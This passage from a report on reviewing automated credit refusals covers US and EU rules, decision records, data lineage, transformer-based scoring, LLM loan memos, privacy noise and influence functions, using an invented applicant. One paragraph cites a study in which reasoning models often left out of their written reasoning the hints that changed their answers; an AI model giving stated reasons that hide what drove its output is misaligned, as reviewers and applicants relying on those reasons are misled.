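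The OCC lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at. Its sixteen topics include human oversight, data governance and documentation. The framework suggests closer human control where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how advanced the technology is. It applies mainly to generative systems and agents. If the lender in the example used a language model to find salary payments in the applicant's bank statements, an examiner might consult the framework for that step and the April guidance for the boosted-tree model that produced the score. Neither document entitles the applicant to an explanation or a review.

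Federal Reserve officials have emphasised different risks. In a July 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, Vice Chair Michelle Bowman suggested that AI could make credit more widely available and said supervisors should not micromanage banks' decisions. In November, Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending, PYMNTS reported. But in September, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers*, he had recommended assessing people with criminal records using cash-flow data and other alternatives to the usual credit history, because their current finances may be better than their credit files suggest.

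A record of rent paid on time can help a person with little credit history, while a variable built from addresses and rent levels may mostly reflect where people of a certain race live. An input labelled "rental score" could be either, so a bank has to know which records went into the score and how the supplier combined them.

### State enforcement and appeals to a human

States can go further than federal law, and Massachusetts has done so in a case about a lender's models. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for discriminatory effects and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest agreed to test its models regularly, set up internal controls for them, and report to the attorney general. No court ruled on the allegations.

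One disputed input was the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their federal loans. According to the attorney general, it disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. If the college's rate is correct, an applicant with a perfect payment record has no false entry to dispute. But if she or a reviewer can trace the input, they will at least see that it describes other people's repayments, not hers. A notice that gave a vague reason such as "education" would hide this.

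The CFPB's 2026 amendment does not prevent states from bringing similar cases under their own laws. In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, attorneys general from fourteen states, including Massachusetts, California and New York, say their states' laws still prohibit unjustified discriminatory effects in lending and other areas.

Colorado came closest to a European right of review with the AI law it passed in 2024. If a high-risk AI system played a substantial part in refusing someone a loan, the lender would have to disclose the reasons and the type and source of the data the system had processed. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and kept debating changes, so an applicant relying on the law would need to check which version is in force. The 2024 text also exempted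 banks whose supervisors imposed substantially equivalent requirements. The federal guidance of April 2026 imposes no requirements, so it would hardly qualify.

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, generally let consumers opt out of automation in significant decisions, including those about loans. A company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law and the FCRA already regulate, so an ordinary refusal based on a credit bureau's report and the applicant's bank records may fall largely outside the rules.

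## Rebuilding the decision and tracing each input

Suppose the invented applicant asks for a review, and a reviewer opens her file eight weeks after the refusal. He sees a score of 560, a cut-off of 610 and three inputs. He has to confirm that the lender's software used these figures on the day of the decision, then trace each input back to the records behind it. How far he gets depends on what the lender and each of its suppliers saved.

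### Running the same model again

The reviewer starts with the decision record, which is whatever the lender saved when the software refused her: the inputs, the model version, the score, the rules and the outcome. He or a colleague then runs the saved inputs through that version of the model and compares the result with 560.

If the model returns 560, the reviewer can use the record. If it returns 571, something has changed since the refusal, perhaps a value, the model or a setting. Any explanation he draws from the rerun would then be for a score of 571, not the 560 at which the lender refused her.

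A matching score is necessary but does not prove much, because different inputs can produce the same score. If no tree in the lender's model has a credit use threshold between 82% and 85%, credit use of 82% gives the same score as 85%. The reviewer therefore also recalculates each input from the saved data and compares it with the saved value.

Rerunning a credit decision may require several saved parts besides the model. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a boosted-tree model on LendingClub loans and separately saved the model, the program that prepares the inputs, a calibrator, the software that explains predictions, and the cut-off. He then reloaded them to check that the outputs stayed the same.

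The calibrator adjusts the model's raw output so that about 20% of borrowers given a predicted risk of 20% actually default. On loans from 2018, the raw predictions missed the observed default rates by about 29 percentage points on average, and the calibrated ones by about 6. The cut-off, a 23% risk of default, applies to the calibrated figure. A reviewer who reloaded the model without the calibrator would compare the wrong number with the cut-off and could conclude that the system had rejected someone it had accepted. CredWise is an academic prototype, and Tiwari tested whole batches of old loans, so he did not show that a lender could do the same for one contested refusal months later.

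### What to save, and as of when

The table lists what the lender would need to have saved on the day of the refusal, here 10 September.

| What to save | In the invented case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time of the decision | 10 September, 14:02 | The reviewer cannot tell which data and model were current |
| Every input as the model received it, including blanks | 1 default, 85%, 1,900 euros | Later values get into the rerun |
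| The data the lender received | The bureau's report, the bank transactions | Nobody can recalculate an input |
| Version of the software that calculates the inputs | The program that picks out income payments | A corrected program hides an old error |
| Version of the model and of any later adjustment | The boosted-tree model and the conversion of its output into points | The rerun returns a different score |
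| Score, cut-off and other rules | 560 and 610 | The reviewer may apply today's cut-off to an old score |
| Outcome, and who or what decided | Refusal by software | The lender cannot show whether a person took part |

The record should keep missing values blank because many models treat them differently from known values. If the program that saves the inputs writes a zero when income is unknown, the rerun will score the applicant as having no income.

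To reproduce the score, the reviewer must use the values the lender had at the time, even if they were wrong. Suppose the applicant's card provider raised her limit on 1 September but did not report this to the bureau until 20 September. The lender, deciding on 10 September, would have used the old limit. The reviewer needs that old limit to reproduce the score, but needs the new one to judge whether the refusal was right, because it was already in effect on 10 September.

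A database can show both what was true on the day of a credit decision and what the company had on record that day if each entry has two dates, one for when the fact became true and one for when the company recorded it. A correction must add a new entry and leave the old one in place. Many systems store only the latest value, so a reviewer who rebuilds the inputs from such a system may use information that nobody had when the decision was made. Tiwari removed the amount of the borrower's last payment from his training data because it exists only after the lender has issued the loan.

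Research on documenting machine learning often has a different purpose. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists items to record about training data, such as its source, who collected it and when, and who decided what to exclude. It separates the data's history from the model's history, which covers how people built, trained and changed the model. Both can help explain why version 5 of a model scores people differently from version 4. To reproduce the score of 560, however, the lender needs the finished model and that applicant's values.

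### When the original score does not come back

The most common obstacle is probably overwritten data. If the lender saved only the score and the cut-off, the reviewer must order a new report from the bureau, and eight weeks of payments and new balances will have changed it. The applicant may, for example, have paid off part of her credit card. The new score then reflects her situation in November rather than at the time of the decision.

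Silent model updates cause a similar problem. Even when models don't keep learning after deployment, staff replace them, correct the software that prepares their inputs and update the code libraries they run on. A label such as "version 4.2" is weak evidence of which model was used if someone can replace the file and keep the label. The lender can protect itself by saving a hash of the model file with each decision. A hash is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file.

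An error is especially easy to miss once it has been corrected. A lender that asked Equifax for a new score after the company had fixed its 2022 coding error would have received the right number, and its reviewer would have had no way to see why the applicant had failed. To reproduce a decision, the lender has to use the original inputs, including any errors.

The hardest case is a vendor-hosted score, where the lender sends the applicant's data to another company's computer and gets back a number. The vendor may change its model without telling anyone. In the contract, the lender can ask for a version number with every score, continued access to old versions and a rerun on request. Without such terms, it can save the vendor's number as an input and rerun only its own model. The final score will then match, but this does not verify the vendor's part of the calculation, and a reviewer who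 is unaware of that may think the whole decision has been reproduced.

Very small differences are usually harmless. Two versions of a code library may round differently in the sixth decimal place, which matters only if it moves a value across a threshold in one of the trees. The lender can set a tolerance in advance, such as any difference of less than one point.

If the reviewer still cannot reproduce the score of 560, he can continue the review by checking the source records or assessing the applicant afresh. But he cannot honestly tell her why the software refused her, and he has a good reason not to rely on the score.

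### Lineage as a graph

Once the score matches, the reviewer checks where the inputs came from. Lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from and how it was changed. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) lists several uses for it, including quickly tracing an error to its source.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such accounts in 2013, called PROV. It has three basic terms:

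| Term | Meaning | Examples from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing with fixed content | The bureau's entry, the figure of 85%, the score of 560 |
| Activity | Something that happens over time, uses entities and produces new ones | Adding up debts, running the model |
| Agent | A person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or entity | The company that reported the default, the bureau, the lender |

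Entities, activities and agents are the nodes of a graph, connected by links such as "used" or "was generated by". Each link has a direction, so the reviewer can start from the score and trace it back one step at a time.

Tracing works only if each entity's content is fixed. "The balance in the report the lender received on 10 September" is therefore a better entity than "the applicant's balance", which changes every month. If a bank later corrects the balance, the correction is a new entity linked to the old one.

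A hash can show that a file is unchanged, but not how the file relates to the decision. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on how organisations run machine-learning systems, provenance models based on W3C PROV record that relationship by linking data sets, processing steps, machine-learning models and human approvals. AIPassport, one of the systems it describes, presents this machine-readable record in a form that auditors can read. Few loan officers can query a graph database, so a credit reviewer would need a similar readable version.

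If a lender uses AI agents for some of the steps, the graph needs more entries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a chain from the source data to the decision and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. If one agent picked out the applicant's salary payments and another calculated the average, the reviewer could then see which agent had missed a payment.

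### One false record behind two inputs

The invented applicant's file contains three debts. She owes 800 euros on a credit card with a limit of 1,200 euros, and has used 300 euros of an 800-euro overdraft. The third debt is the reported default, an unpaid phone bill of 600 euros. (The 8,500 and 10,000 euros used earlier to illustrate an outdated limit were a separate example.)

Here is the graph in simplified form, read from left to right:

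```
560 <- model run <- 1 default    <- count            <- phone bill, 600 euros
                 <- 85%          <- sum and division <- phone bill, 600 euros

<- credit card, 800 of 1,200 euros

<- overdraft, 300 of 800 euros
                 <- 1,900 euros  <- average          <- incoming payments on her account
```

The reviewer first recalculates the average income from the saved transactions and gets 1,900 euros, so the software made no mistake there. The entry for the phone bill names a debt collector, which had bought the debt from a phone company. At the reviewer's request, the bureau asks the collector for the original contract. The date of birth on it is not the applicant's, and the debt belongs to a woman with the same name.

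A reviewer who checked the inputs one at a time might now change the number of defaults from 1 to 0 and leave the rest alone. But the same 600 euros are also part of the 85%. The lender's software divides all the debts in the file by all the credit limits:

with the phone bill: (800 + 300 + 600) / (1,200 + 800) = 1,700 / 2,000 = 85%

without it: (800 + 300) / (1,200 + 800) = 1,100 / 2,000 = 55%

The true ratio is therefore 55%. The error was easy to overlook because the applicant does have a credit card and an overdraft, and no label on the 85% mentions a default. If she had received a list of reasons for the refusal, the default and her credit use would have looked like two separate problems.

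Removing a false record can also change the total credit limit, which is the bottom of the fraction. Here only the total debt falls, because a phone bill has no credit limit. If the 600 euros had been the balance on another woman's credit card with a limit of 1,000 euros, the file would have shown 1,700 / 3,000, or about 57%. Removing the card would have lowered the debt by 600 euros and the total limit by 1,000 euros, so the ratio would have fallen only to the same 55%.

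To find the second input, the reviewer follows the default back through the graph to the phone bill, then forward to everything calculated from that bill. With only three inputs, he might notice the connection without a graph. But a model with 200 inputs could use the same debt in the number of open accounts, the total owed, the months since the last missed payment and several ratios, and without a graph he would almost certainly miss one. The false record lowers the score through both inputs, so he has to correct both before he can tell what the applicant would have scored.

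### Tables, columns and single records

The graph above links individual records. Most companies store something coarser, because detail costs money.

| Level of lineage | What the reviewer learns about the 85% | What the lender has to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Table | It came from the table of bureau entries | A few links for each program |
| Column | It is the "balance" column added up and divided by the "limit" column added up | Links for each column, updated whenever someone changes the program |
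| Record | It includes a 600-euro entry from one debt collector | Links for every applicant, and programs that pass each record's number along |

Very large systems tend to trace data only at the first level. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes a system at Meta that tracks data through graphs with billions of points. The system records which process produced a table but does not check whether the process calculated the contents correctly. According to the paper, the W3C vocabulary suits the same level of files and activities. The standard allows a lender to treat a single bureau entry as an entity, as in the example above, but does not require it.

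Most of a lender's cost for tracing inputs is programming, and storage is a small part. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 applications a month with 60 source records each would produce 6 million links. At 100 bytes a link, they would take up 600 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. The programming is expensive because each program that filters, merges or averages data has to carry the record numbers through to its result, and older programs usually lose them the first time they add values together.

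A lender can avoid much of this work by tracing records only when an applicant asks for a review, which thousands never do. If the lender knows which columns go into the 85%, has kept the bureau's report and can still run the old program, the reviewer can repeat the calculation for that applicant and see which entries it uses. The method fails if any of the three is missing, so the lender still has to keep old data and software, though it doesn't have to store the links.

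It also fails for choices the program did not save. The CompProv paper points out that no tool can collect a value the program never recorded. In one of its scientific examples, seven of thirteen inputs used to calibrate a calculation could not be recovered from the published record. The same problem can arise if an income program sorts payments into "salary" and "other", saves only the average and is later updated. The reviewer would have every transaction but would not know which ones were used to calculate the 1,900 euros.

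### How far banks have got

The best evidence on lineage at banks comes from rules written for another purpose, the reporting of risk. In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks could not quickly add up how much they could lose if a particular client or group of clients failed. In response, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published BCBS 239 in January 2013, a set of principles for collecting and reporting risk data. Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, counts 11 principles for the most important banks and 3 for their supervisors. The banks had three years to comply and still have not finished ten years after that deadline.

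In 2016 the ECB began a review of 25 large banks and found that none fully followed the principles. Many needed 40 working days or more to produce a monthly risk report, and some had miscalculated important risk figures on a large scale. The Basel Committee's 2023 report covered 31 of the world's largest banks, of which two complied fully, according to Atlan's *BCBS 239 Data Lineage*, a page by a seller of lineage software. The Committee said in its announcement, reprinted in The Asian Banker's *Basel Committee reports progress on risk data aggregation principles*, that every bank needed further effort to reach full compliance or keep it.

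Progress since then has been slow. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) reports that the average rating for this area was no better than a year earlier, and that inspectors found weaknesses in data accuracy and in the systems that hold the data.

Lineage seems to be among the hardest parts. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) attributes this to old computer systems, scattered data and the effort of keeping lineage up to date as programs change. WatersTechnology's *Banks hate data lineage, but regulators keep demanding it* reports that data managers at ten banks ranked lineage last and regulatory reporting first for recent progress in automation. According to Deloitte's *BCBS 239 benchmark survey 2026*, most banks now aim to trace figures from the report back to the original system, but the level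 of detail varies. Many lack detailed lineage for the spreadsheets and small programs that employees build themselves.

None of this directly measures whether a bank can trace one applicant's default. The principles are about totals, such as a bank's exposure to one industry, and a total can be accurate enough for its purpose even if one namesake's phone bill is in the wrong file. The ECB's guide covers risk reports, important risk indicators and the main internal risk models. For these, the ECB expects lineage for each "data attribute", which usually means a column in a table. Solidatus' *What is Data Lineage?*, another software seller's page, quotes a reply in which the ECB said that lineage showing only which systems pass data to each other is not enough. A bank that fully met this standard could tell the reviewer which columns produced the 85%, but he would still need the individual entries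 to find the phone bill.

The comparison can also be unfair to the banks. A group-wide risk report may combine data from subsidiaries in twenty countries, while a decision on one small loan may rest on a single bureau report and one set of bank transactions, both fetched in the same minute. A bank that struggles with the first task might manage the second quite well. The poor ratings make it unwise to assume that reviewers can trace applications, though I would not read them as proof that reviewers cannot.

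One idea from these rules is also useful for reviewing credit decisions. The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2024) explains that each piece of data should have an owner, which is the part of the bank that first entered it into the bank's systems. The owner must make sure that errors are corrected at the source. The bank can use lineage to identify the owner. To correct an error in the applicant's income, the reviewer could go to the team that imports bank transactions. The internal owner of the phone bill data can correct only the bank's copy, because the source is another company, and the rules for banks do not apply to most bureaus, debt collectors or data brokers.

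### Where the trail breaks outside the lender

In the invented case, the phone bill passed through three companies before it reached the lender. The phone company gave it an invoice number, the collector a case number and the bureau an entry number. The reviewer can trace the bill only if each company saved its supplier's number beside its own. If the collector had sold the debt and the buyer had received only a spreadsheet of names and amounts, the link to the contract might have been lost, even though the contract was still in the phone company's archive.

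Data brokers, which buy and resell data about people, can make inputs harder to trace. A broker may merge addresses from five sellers and keep the most recent one for each person. Unless it also records which seller supplied that address, it cannot identify the source later.

The least reliable step in the applicant's case was the bureau's decision about whose debt it was. The collector's entry had a name and an old address but no date of birth. Both women had lived in the same apartment block at different times, and the bureau's software accepted the match.

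Lineage records often leave out the matching step. If the graph only links the entry to the applicant's file, a reviewer can't tell a wrong match from a right one. In PROV terms, the match is an activity, and the bureau should record it as one, including which rule the software applied, which details agreed, and which were missing. If the reviewer had seen "name and former address agree, date of birth missing", he would have known what to ask for before anyone searched for the contract.

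Some bureaus may also keep no history of a file, so they can report what it contains today but not what they sent to the lender on 10 September. The lender can avoid depending on the bureau by saving the report it received. A saved report does not help with scores that the bureau calculated from data it never passed on. Only the bureau can supply the old values of that data, and they are lost if it has overwritten them.

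### How long to keep the record

A lender that wants to be able to review any refusal has a reason to save everything, but data protection law gives it reasons not to. Bank transactions can reveal a person's illnesses, religion or trade union membership. A rejected applicant is not a customer and may reasonably expect the lender to delete her data.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 19 requires the system's developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the lender that uses the system. Banks keep these logs with the other documents financial law requires. These duties start in December 2027, like the Act's other main duties for credit scoring.

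The Act does not require these logs to form a decision record. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their face, and those logs must include the input data that led to a match. For credit scoring, it requires only that the logs help detect risks and monitor the system. A line with the date, the model version, the score of 560 and the word "refused" might meet this requirement, but the reviewer could not rerun anything from it.

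Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company may keep data that identify a person only for as long as its purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, which limits the conflict between the two. The GDPR sets no fixed period. If the purpose is to let the applicant contest the refusal, the lender needs the record for as long as she can do so. The Consumer Credit Directive supports this, since it requires lenders to document and keep the information behind the assessment.

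The lender can satisfy both laws most easily by setting a separate period for each kind of material. The periods below are suggestions, and no law requires this division.

| Material | How much it reveals about the applicant | Possible period |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions of the model and of the programs that calculate inputs | Little or nothing | Several years |
| Inputs, score, rules and outcome | Her financial situation in outline | Until she can no longer contest the refusal |
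| The bureau's report | Her debts and who reported them | The same, with access only for reviews, complaints and audits |
| Payments counted as income | Her employer and pay | The same |
| All other bank transactions | Much of her private life | A few months |

If the software missed a second salary, deleting the other transactions also deletes the evidence of it. But the applicant can usually download her old statements from her bank, and the lender can ask for them if she objects to the income figure. The lender can't recover a bureau report this way, so the report should be kept for the longer period.

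Six months would often be too short for the rest, because an applicant may not learn that something is wrong until a second lender refuses her. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. In Germany, most civil claims expire three years after the end of the year in which they arose and the claimant learned of them. A data protection authority might still find three years too long for someone who never became a customer, so the lender should be able to explain why it needs each item. Once an applicant has asked for a review, the lender should suspend deletion until the dispute is over, since the GDPR allows companies to keep data they need for legal claims.

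When the bureau removes the phone bill from the applicant's file, the lender should stop using it but keep it in the record of 10 September. The software did count a debt of 600 euros, even though the applicant did not owe it. The lender can add a note that the debt belonged to someone else. If it deleted the value, the rerun would no longer return 560, and the applicant would lose the best evidence that the refusal rested on another woman's debt.

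## Models whose inputs cannot be traced one by one

In the invented case, the reviewer could trace the 85% back to the phone bill because the lender's software had only added up debts and divided them by credit limits. Some lending systems include a step that nobody can retrace. A neural network may turn a bank statement into a thousand unlabelled numbers, or a data company may make its figures less exact to protect people's privacy. The reviewer can often still change a record, run the model again and see what happens to the score, provided the lender has saved what he needs.

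### Bank transactions as a list of numbers

Nubank, a digital bank founded in Brazil, uses a neural network that reads customers' transactions directly. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, describe the model, nuFormer, which helps decide on credit for more than 100 million customers. It works in four steps:

1. Software turns each transaction into short codes called tokens. A salary of 1,900 euros paid on Friday 28 August would become one token for "incoming", one for the amount, and three for the month, day and weekday. Further tokens spell out the description, such as the employer's name.
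2. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, reads the tokens in order. Nubank first trains it to predict the next token, so that it picks up patterns in how people earn and spend.
3. After the last token, the transformer produces a list of numbers that represents the customer's transactions. In the larger version the list has 1,024 numbers.
4. Another network condenses 291 ordinary inputs, including average spending and bureau scores, into a second list. A final network combines the two lists and predicts whether the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

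Tracing stops at step 3, because none of the 1,024 numbers stands for income or rent, and one salary payment can affect all of them. Some detail is lost earlier. Nubank uses only 21 tokens for amounts, each covering a range, so an error of 20 euros may not change the token the network receives.

Nubank measured nuFormer's gain in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaults as riskier than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. nuFormer raised the AUC by 1.25% in the main market and 1.81% in a second one, compared with a boosted-tree model that used only the ordinary inputs. A version for lending raised it by 2.23%. These gains are relative, so an AUC of 0.750 in the main market would become about 0.759. Braithwaite and colleagues, who work at Nubank, call this three times the usual gain from a new model that makes a real difference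 to the business.

A reviewer can test whether a transaction mattered by deleting it and running the model again, which takes very little computing time. Nubank's daily run takes about five hours on 60 powerful graphics processors, or roughly 0.01 seconds of processor time per customer. The network reads up to 2,048 tokens, enough for about 160 transactions. Testing each of them would take less than two seconds of processor time, and testing every pair would take about two minutes. Preparing the test would take more effort than running it, since someone has to load the old model and data.

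The results can mislead, however. If the network's input includes several salary payments from the same employer, deleting one may hardly change the score, even though the applicant's income matters a lot. The reviewer would have to delete all the payments together, which he would only think to do if he already suspected that her salary was the issue. Some of the 291 ordinary inputs may also be calculated from the same payments, and he would have to recalculate those as well.

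The reviewer also needs the transactions as they stood on the day of the decision. A payment may be pending, then approved, then reversed. Nubank gives the network each transaction as it was on the scoring date and compares current records with old snapshots. This is how it found that early repayments of buy-now-pay-later purchases were changing the dates of transactions. Nubank does this to keep later information out of its model, but a reviewer could use the same snapshots.

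A lender could also keep a second model that uses only the ordinary inputs. In a smaller Nubank test, leaving out the transformer lowered the AUC by 0.96%, while leaving out the ordinary inputs lowered it by 2.83%. If the second model would have accepted a rejected applicant, the reviewer has a good reason to read her bank statements. Lenders may be tempted to drop the human-readable inputs that the second model needs. Nubank found that it could remove 90% of the hand-made transaction inputs that duplicated what the network had learned, with no loss of accuracy.

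Revolut, a British digital bank, trained a similar model on 24 billion events from 26 million customers and adapted it to credit scoring, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business transactions. The events include payments, trading, communications and app activity, so a source record might be a tap on a screen. *PRAGMA* (2026), the paper on Revolut's model, describes adapting one shared network to six tasks. To repeat a credit decision, a lender with such a system would have to save both the shared network and the credit version built on it.

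### A bureau score as one input

When a lender feeds a bureau's score into its own model, the lender has a record of the score but not of the data behind it. Other inputs may also reflect the judgements of other companies or departments, though less obviously. Two of the 18 inputs in Tiwari's CredWise model are LendingClub's own risk grade for the loan and the interest rate it charged. If an explanation named the grade as the main reason for a refusal, the applicant would learn only that an earlier assessment had gone against her.

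The reviewer can still connect the two models without seeing inside either. Suppose another lender uses SCHUFA's new score as an input, and an applicant has a score of 520, including the 100 points SCHUFA gives for a default settled last month. Without the default, she would get 264 points for that criterion, for a total of 684. The lender's reviewer replaces 520 with 684 and runs the lender's model again. If the result passes the cut-off, the default changed the outcome, and it is worth checking whether the default was really hers.

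The 684 may be too low, because a false default can come with a second entry that lowers the score. According to SCHUFA, an inquiry by a debt collector preparing to report a default also lowers a person's score for 12 months. The bureau would have to recalculate the score with both entries removed. If its formula is secret, only the bureau can do this, but it can provide the result without disclosing the formula. The court in Bayreuth ordered a bureau to supply figures of this kind.

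An applicant may bring the lender a figure that is weeks old, which can make the comparison unreliable. Huertas says in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA updates the data and scores in its free consumer account at the start of each quarter. The reviewer also cannot put a new SCHUFA score into a model that expects an old one, because the old scores were percentages and 98.5% does not convert to 985 points.

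### Language models that read files and draft memos

Banks are using AI to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). A loan memo summarises an application for the people who decide on it, and may recommend a decision.

Traceability depends on what the lender asks the language model to do. If the model copies figures out of documents and gives the page and line for each, a reviewer can check them against the originals. The income of 1,900 euros would be as easy to trace as before, and perhaps easier. But if the model recommends refusing the loan "because income is irregular", it generated that reason as text in the same way as the recommendation, and the reason is not a log of the calculation that produced the recommendation.

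Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how far such reasons can be trusted in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old and the questions were not about loans, but a lender would still need evidence about its own system before copying a memo's reasons into a notice to the applicant.

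The reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the file. Suppose the file contains a landlord's letter about late rent that the memo does not mention. Because a language model can give different answers to the same request, the reviewer runs it 20 times with the letter and 20 times without. If it recommends refusal 18 times with the letter and 7 times without, the letter affected the recommendation, whatever reason the memo gives. Forty runs on one file should be cheap. But the test requires that the lender saved the documents and the exact instructions, and that the vendor still offers the same version of the model. If the vendor has retired that version, the reviewer can still check the memo's facts but cannot test what drove the recommendation.

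Lenders can avoid part of the problem by not using language models to calculate the score. CredWise calculates the risk with boosted trees, looks up the lending policy separately, and leaves the decision to a person. In Tiwari's tests, the best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, and the system sent 43 of 45 requests to the right component. However, he tested the combined output on only one applicant and mainly checked that all its parts were present and valid, which is too little to show whether a loan officer could rely on the written summary.

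### Data blurred or pooled for privacy

Some suppliers alter data so that nobody can trace a figure to a person. The mildest method is to replace names and account numbers with codes. As long as the supplier keeps the key, it can find the original record for a reviewer.

Random noise is harder to undo. Suppose a data company sells lenders the share of people in each neighbourhood who have a default. In the applicant's neighbourhood, the true figure is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Before publishing the count, the company adds a random number large enough to hide whether any one person is included, a method called differential privacy. With typical noise (Laplace noise with the privacy setting ε = 0.5), the published count would be within 6 of the true count 95% of the time, giving the lender a figure between 3.5% and 6.5%.

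The reviewer cannot find out whether the false default is among the 20, but he can run the lender's model with 3.5% and then with 6.5%. If the applicant fails both times, the noise probably made no difference. If she passes at 3.5% and fails at 6.5%, chance may have decided her application, and he should not let the figure count against her. For this test, the supplier has to disclose how much noise it added.

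The loss of traceability matters less here than it may seem, because one false default among 400 people changes the figure by only a quarter of a percentage point. A better objection, which the applicant can raise without tracing any data, is that the figure mostly describes her neighbours.

Banks can also train a model together without sharing their records. In federated learning, each bank trains the shared model on its own customers' data and sends the others only the resulting changes. The lender still has all of the applicant's inputs, but it cannot see the other banks' training data.

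### Whether the reviewer needs the training data

Every score depends on other people's records, because the model learned from them how borrowers with certain inputs tend to repay. Nubank trained nuFormer on 203 million examples. In principle, a reviewer could ask which of those examples lowered an applicant's score.

The direct way to find out is to remove one training record, train the model again and compare the scores. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

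change in prediction ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training records, z is the removed record, and f(x) is the prediction for the applicant. L(z) is the model's error on the removed record, and its slope ∇L(z) is how that error changes as the model's parameters, the numbers it adjusts in training, change. H describes how sharply the error across all the records rises when the parameters move away from their trained values, and ∇f(x) describes how strongly the applicant's prediction responds when the parameters move.

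For example, in the invented group of 1,000 people with a reported default, 192 failed to repay, so a model that predicts the average for everyone gives each person a risk of 19.2%. With squared error as the measure (halved, as is usual), ∇f(x) and H both equal 1, and for a person who failed to repay, ∇L(z) is 0.192 − 1 = −0.808. Dividing by 1,000 gives a change of about −0.0008, so removing this person lowers the predicted risk from 19.2% to about 19.12%. Recalculating the average without them also gives about 19.12% (191 / 999).

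The formula is reliable for simple models. Koh and Liang, who brought influence functions into modern machine learning in 2017, found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic regression. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) reported much worse results for deep networks, where accuracy depended on the network's size and training settings. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they did poorly in most of its tests. The formula cannot be applied directly to boosted trees, because a tree's yes-or-no questions have no slopes. Researchers have adapted it, but a lender with a modest data set could simply retrain the trees.

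Even an exact answer would seldom settle an individual case. In a training set of a thousand records, a single record moved the prediction by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and real training sets are far larger. The most influential records will often be accurate ones about borrowers who resemble the applicant. If the reviewer learned that a stranger's default in 2023 had slightly raised the applicant's predicted risk, he would have nothing to correct and could not show her the record.

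Errors in training data matter when they affect many records at once, for example if a coding error marked thousands of repaid loans as unpaid. The people who test the model are better placed to find such an error than a reviewer with one applicant's file. The reviewer should be able to ask them how many borrowers like the applicant were in the training data and how well the model predicted for those borrowers. If the applicant is self-employed and the model learned from only 40 self-employed people, the reviewer has a reason to give her score less weight.

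Keeping training data traceable also means keeping old records about people. ntv's *Schufa droht folgenschwere Sammelklage* (2026) reports that SCHUFA stores old information about people's loans and contracts. Critics call this collection a "shadow database", and SCHUFA may face a class action over it. Tracing one training record rarely helps an applicant, so individual reviews are a weak reason for a lender to build such an archive.

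### Models simple enough to follow

A lender can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a model that people can follow. The general form is the additive model, which gives every input its own contribution and adds them up:

score = a + f₁(defaults) + f₂(credit use) + f₃(income)

The lender can plot each f as a curve. A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a series of steps. Newer versions learn the curves with small decision trees that each use only one input. A purely additive model misses combinations, such as heavy credit use that is risky only at low incomes. The lender can add terms for pairs of inputs to capture these, and the model remains readable if there are only a few.

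A lender can add monotonic constraints, the one-direction rules from the LendingClub experiment, to almost any model. A boosted-tree model with constraints is still hard to follow, but if a constraint prevents the score from falling when a default is removed, the reviewer knows that correcting a false default cannot hurt the applicant through that input.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA's new score is the best-known recent attempt to make a complicated score simple. It started on 17 March 2026, after companies had been able to test it for almost a year. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, written by a bank that uses it, lists the twelve criteria:

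- payment defaults;
- the ages of the oldest bank contract, the oldest credit card, the current address and the newest revolving credit line, such as an overdraft;
- the past year's inquiries and applications for current accounts and credit cards, and inquiries from outside banking;
- instalment loans taken out in the past year, and the longest remaining term of any instalment loan;
- credit status, a property loan, and whether an identity check exists.

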